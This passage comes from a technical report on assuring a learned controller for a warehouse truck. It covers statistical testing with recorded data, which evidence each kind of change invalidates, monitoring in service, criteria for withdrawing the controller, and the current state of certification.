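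Reusing the points after a pass does not raise the total. If the new controller is safe, the pass was not an error. If it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors do not make it fail again. When every candidate passes, the level for each test rises towards 4.8 per cent instead of shrinking to zero.

The guarantee has five assumptions:

- The cost of each step has a known maximum.
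- The multiplied weights also have a known maximum. If they exceed it, the method cuts them off and may underestimate the cost.
- Nobody trains or chooses a candidate using recordings or test results from the current controller.
- The initial controller is safe or has passed its own test.
- The recordings are independent, and the conditions do not change over time.

The guarantee does not assume that the simulator is accurate. A bad simulator only produces candidates that fail or need more data. The third assumption would be hard to keep in practice, because developers want to train a controller on recordings of its mistakes.

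Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot crossing an area with 16 hazard regions, and a small grid representing a frozen lake. They deliberately made each training simulator too optimistic and repeated every experiment 20 times. Dejavu stayed within its permitted failure rate and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. A fourth method, which learned directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. The production environments were also software, so Dejavu was not tested on a physical machine.

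The method would not work for the truck without changes. The truck's network always gives the same command in a given state, so if a new version brakes at 1.0 m/s² where the old one braked at 0.9, the recordings contain no examples of the new command to reweight. The method's guarantee also only limits the expected cost, whereas the SRS allows no violation in any run.

The amount of data required is a further obstacle. If an encounter with a violation counts as 1 and the limit is 10⁻⁷, the first candidate needs an average of at least 80 million real encounters by the researchers' formula. A fleet of 100 trucks would take 16 years to collect them. For a guarded truck with a limit of 10⁻⁵, the minimum falls to 800,000 encounters, which the same fleet would collect in about two months.

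### What each change invalidates

Changes to the equipment and the warehouse can also invalidate evidence, though seldom all of it.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Simulated encounters, proofs, and paired tests that the network drove | Hazard analysis, forbidden commands, and braking tests that only triggered the independent stop |
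| New onboard computer | Hardware tests, timing and rounding checks | Tests of the trained parameters, if the outputs still agree |
| Different scanner | Scanner model, measurement margins, and the estimate of shared failures | Braking tests |
| New floor coating | Braking values in the rule and the guard, and braking tests | Scanner tests |
| New simulator version | All simulated results | The physical half of the paired tests, unless engineers used it to tune the new version |

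The supplier needs exact records to know which row applies. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends configuration control that covers hardware, software, data, the development of the AI algorithm and third-party code. Without it, a supplier might retrain the truck's network with an updated library and be unable to tell whether the retraining or the library changed the truck's braking.

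### Monitoring the truck in service

SACE covers only the work before a system enters service. TR 5469 calls for using field data to check whether performance still meets its targets, and for intervening when the assumptions behind the safety case no longer hold. Four kinds of record matter for the truck.

*Near-violations* give the earliest warning because they are more common than violations. If simulation predicts that one encounter in 1,000 comes within 20 cm of the limit, a fleet of 100 trucks should log about 14 a day. Thirty a day for a week would show that the simulator or the assumed conditions are wrong, long before the fleet had enough violations to measure their rate. The trucks log measured distances, so engineers have to compare them with the measured distances in the simulator, not the true ones.

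*Guard interventions* include unnecessary stops because the guard adds safety margins, so engineers need to review each intervention and count the real violations. At the assumed limit of 10⁻⁴ violations per hour, the fleet would have about four a month. It would have ten or more in only about one month in 95, so ten is a reasonable alarm level. If the true rate were twice the limit, the alarm would sound in about a third of months.

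Finding violations involving people the scanner missed requires an independent source, such as bumper contacts, staff reports, or fixed cameras above a few aisles.

A model from Hawkins and colleagues makes exits from the ODD easier to classify. It has four states, because the system is either inside or outside the ODD and is either driving itself or not. Two of the transitions should never happen, and both involve starting autonomous operation outside the ODD. A worker could cause one by driving the truck by hand onto a loading ramp and switching it to automatic. The software should block the change and log the attempt.

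*The operating profile* shows whether the tests still represent the warehouse. If the supplier tested with 10 per cent of encounters on wet floors and the trucks now record 14 per cent, the bound on the simulated violation rate rises by a factor of 1.4 in the worst case. The trucks can estimate the floor's grip only when they brake hard enough to test it, so the recorded share needs its own margin.

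### Deciding when to withdraw the controller

The supplier should set the withdrawal criteria before the first truck enters service, when no delivery depends on the answer. They might look like this:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A truck touches a person, or a guard fails to block a violation | Stop the whole fleet |
| Ten or more violations in a month | Reduce the top speed and look for the cause |
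| Wet floors exceed 10 per cent of encounters | Drive at wet-floor speeds until tests cover the new profile |
| A truck starts driving itself outside the ODD | Stop that truck and check the others |

The guarded design allows the fleet about one unblocked violation every two years, so a single violation does not prove that the calculation was wrong. It still justifies a stop, because the engineers cannot tell a rare chance failure from a shared fault until they investigate.

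The truck also needs a fallback. An earlier version of the network is suitable only if its own evidence still applies to the present floor, scanner and traffic. Manual driving is another option, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that operators who rarely take over lose their skills, and that they usually have to take over in difficult or unusual situations. A simple conventional speed controller, already tested with the same guard, avoids both problems but makes deliveries slower.

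### Certificates and official positions

A single news search in October 2026 found no reports of a certification body certifying a learned controller at a stated SIL or refusing to certify one. This is only weak evidence that there have been no such cases, because certificates may not be announced and suppliers have little reason to publish a refusal.

A certificate described as covering AI safety may apply to a component that makes no control decisions. SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026) announces that in March 2026 the testing company certified its first semiconductor product under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The product is a Synopsys hardware module that encrypts, decrypts and authenticates network traffic in AI-based systems such as automated cars. It chooses no commands, so its certification sets no precedent for the truck's neural network.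 SGS adds that assessors had previously applied the specification mostly to complete AI systems or models.

Researchers have published safety cases for learned controllers, but these are not certificates. Imrie and colleagues cite one for a reinforcement learning component on the Quanser QCar, an experimental vehicle. The component's developers applied three stages of AMLAS only after they had built it, so the safety requirements could not shape its training.

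TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, states that only a few established procedures make AI test results usable in conformity assessment. The statement appears in an announcement of its partnership with the testing firm QuantPi, whose platform it plans to use. The platform describes an AI system's behaviour with statistical confidence limits and needs no access to the system's parameters or training data. A supplier can therefore keep the network secret, but an assessor without the training records cannot check whether the test scenarios were new to the network. The announcement promotes a commercial service and gives no SIL for any controller.

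Regulators of driverless cars have moved in a similar direction. The UN rules of 2026 rely more on the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass marks. In Britain, according to the IET, safety authorities normally expect a supplier to follow recognised standards and codes of practice, but the supplier may argue from first principles where none exist. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is high. Its working group included former inspectors from the nuclear and workplace safety regulators, but the guidance is not either regulator's official position. For the truck, the precautionary choice is a guard that meets SIL 2 on its own.
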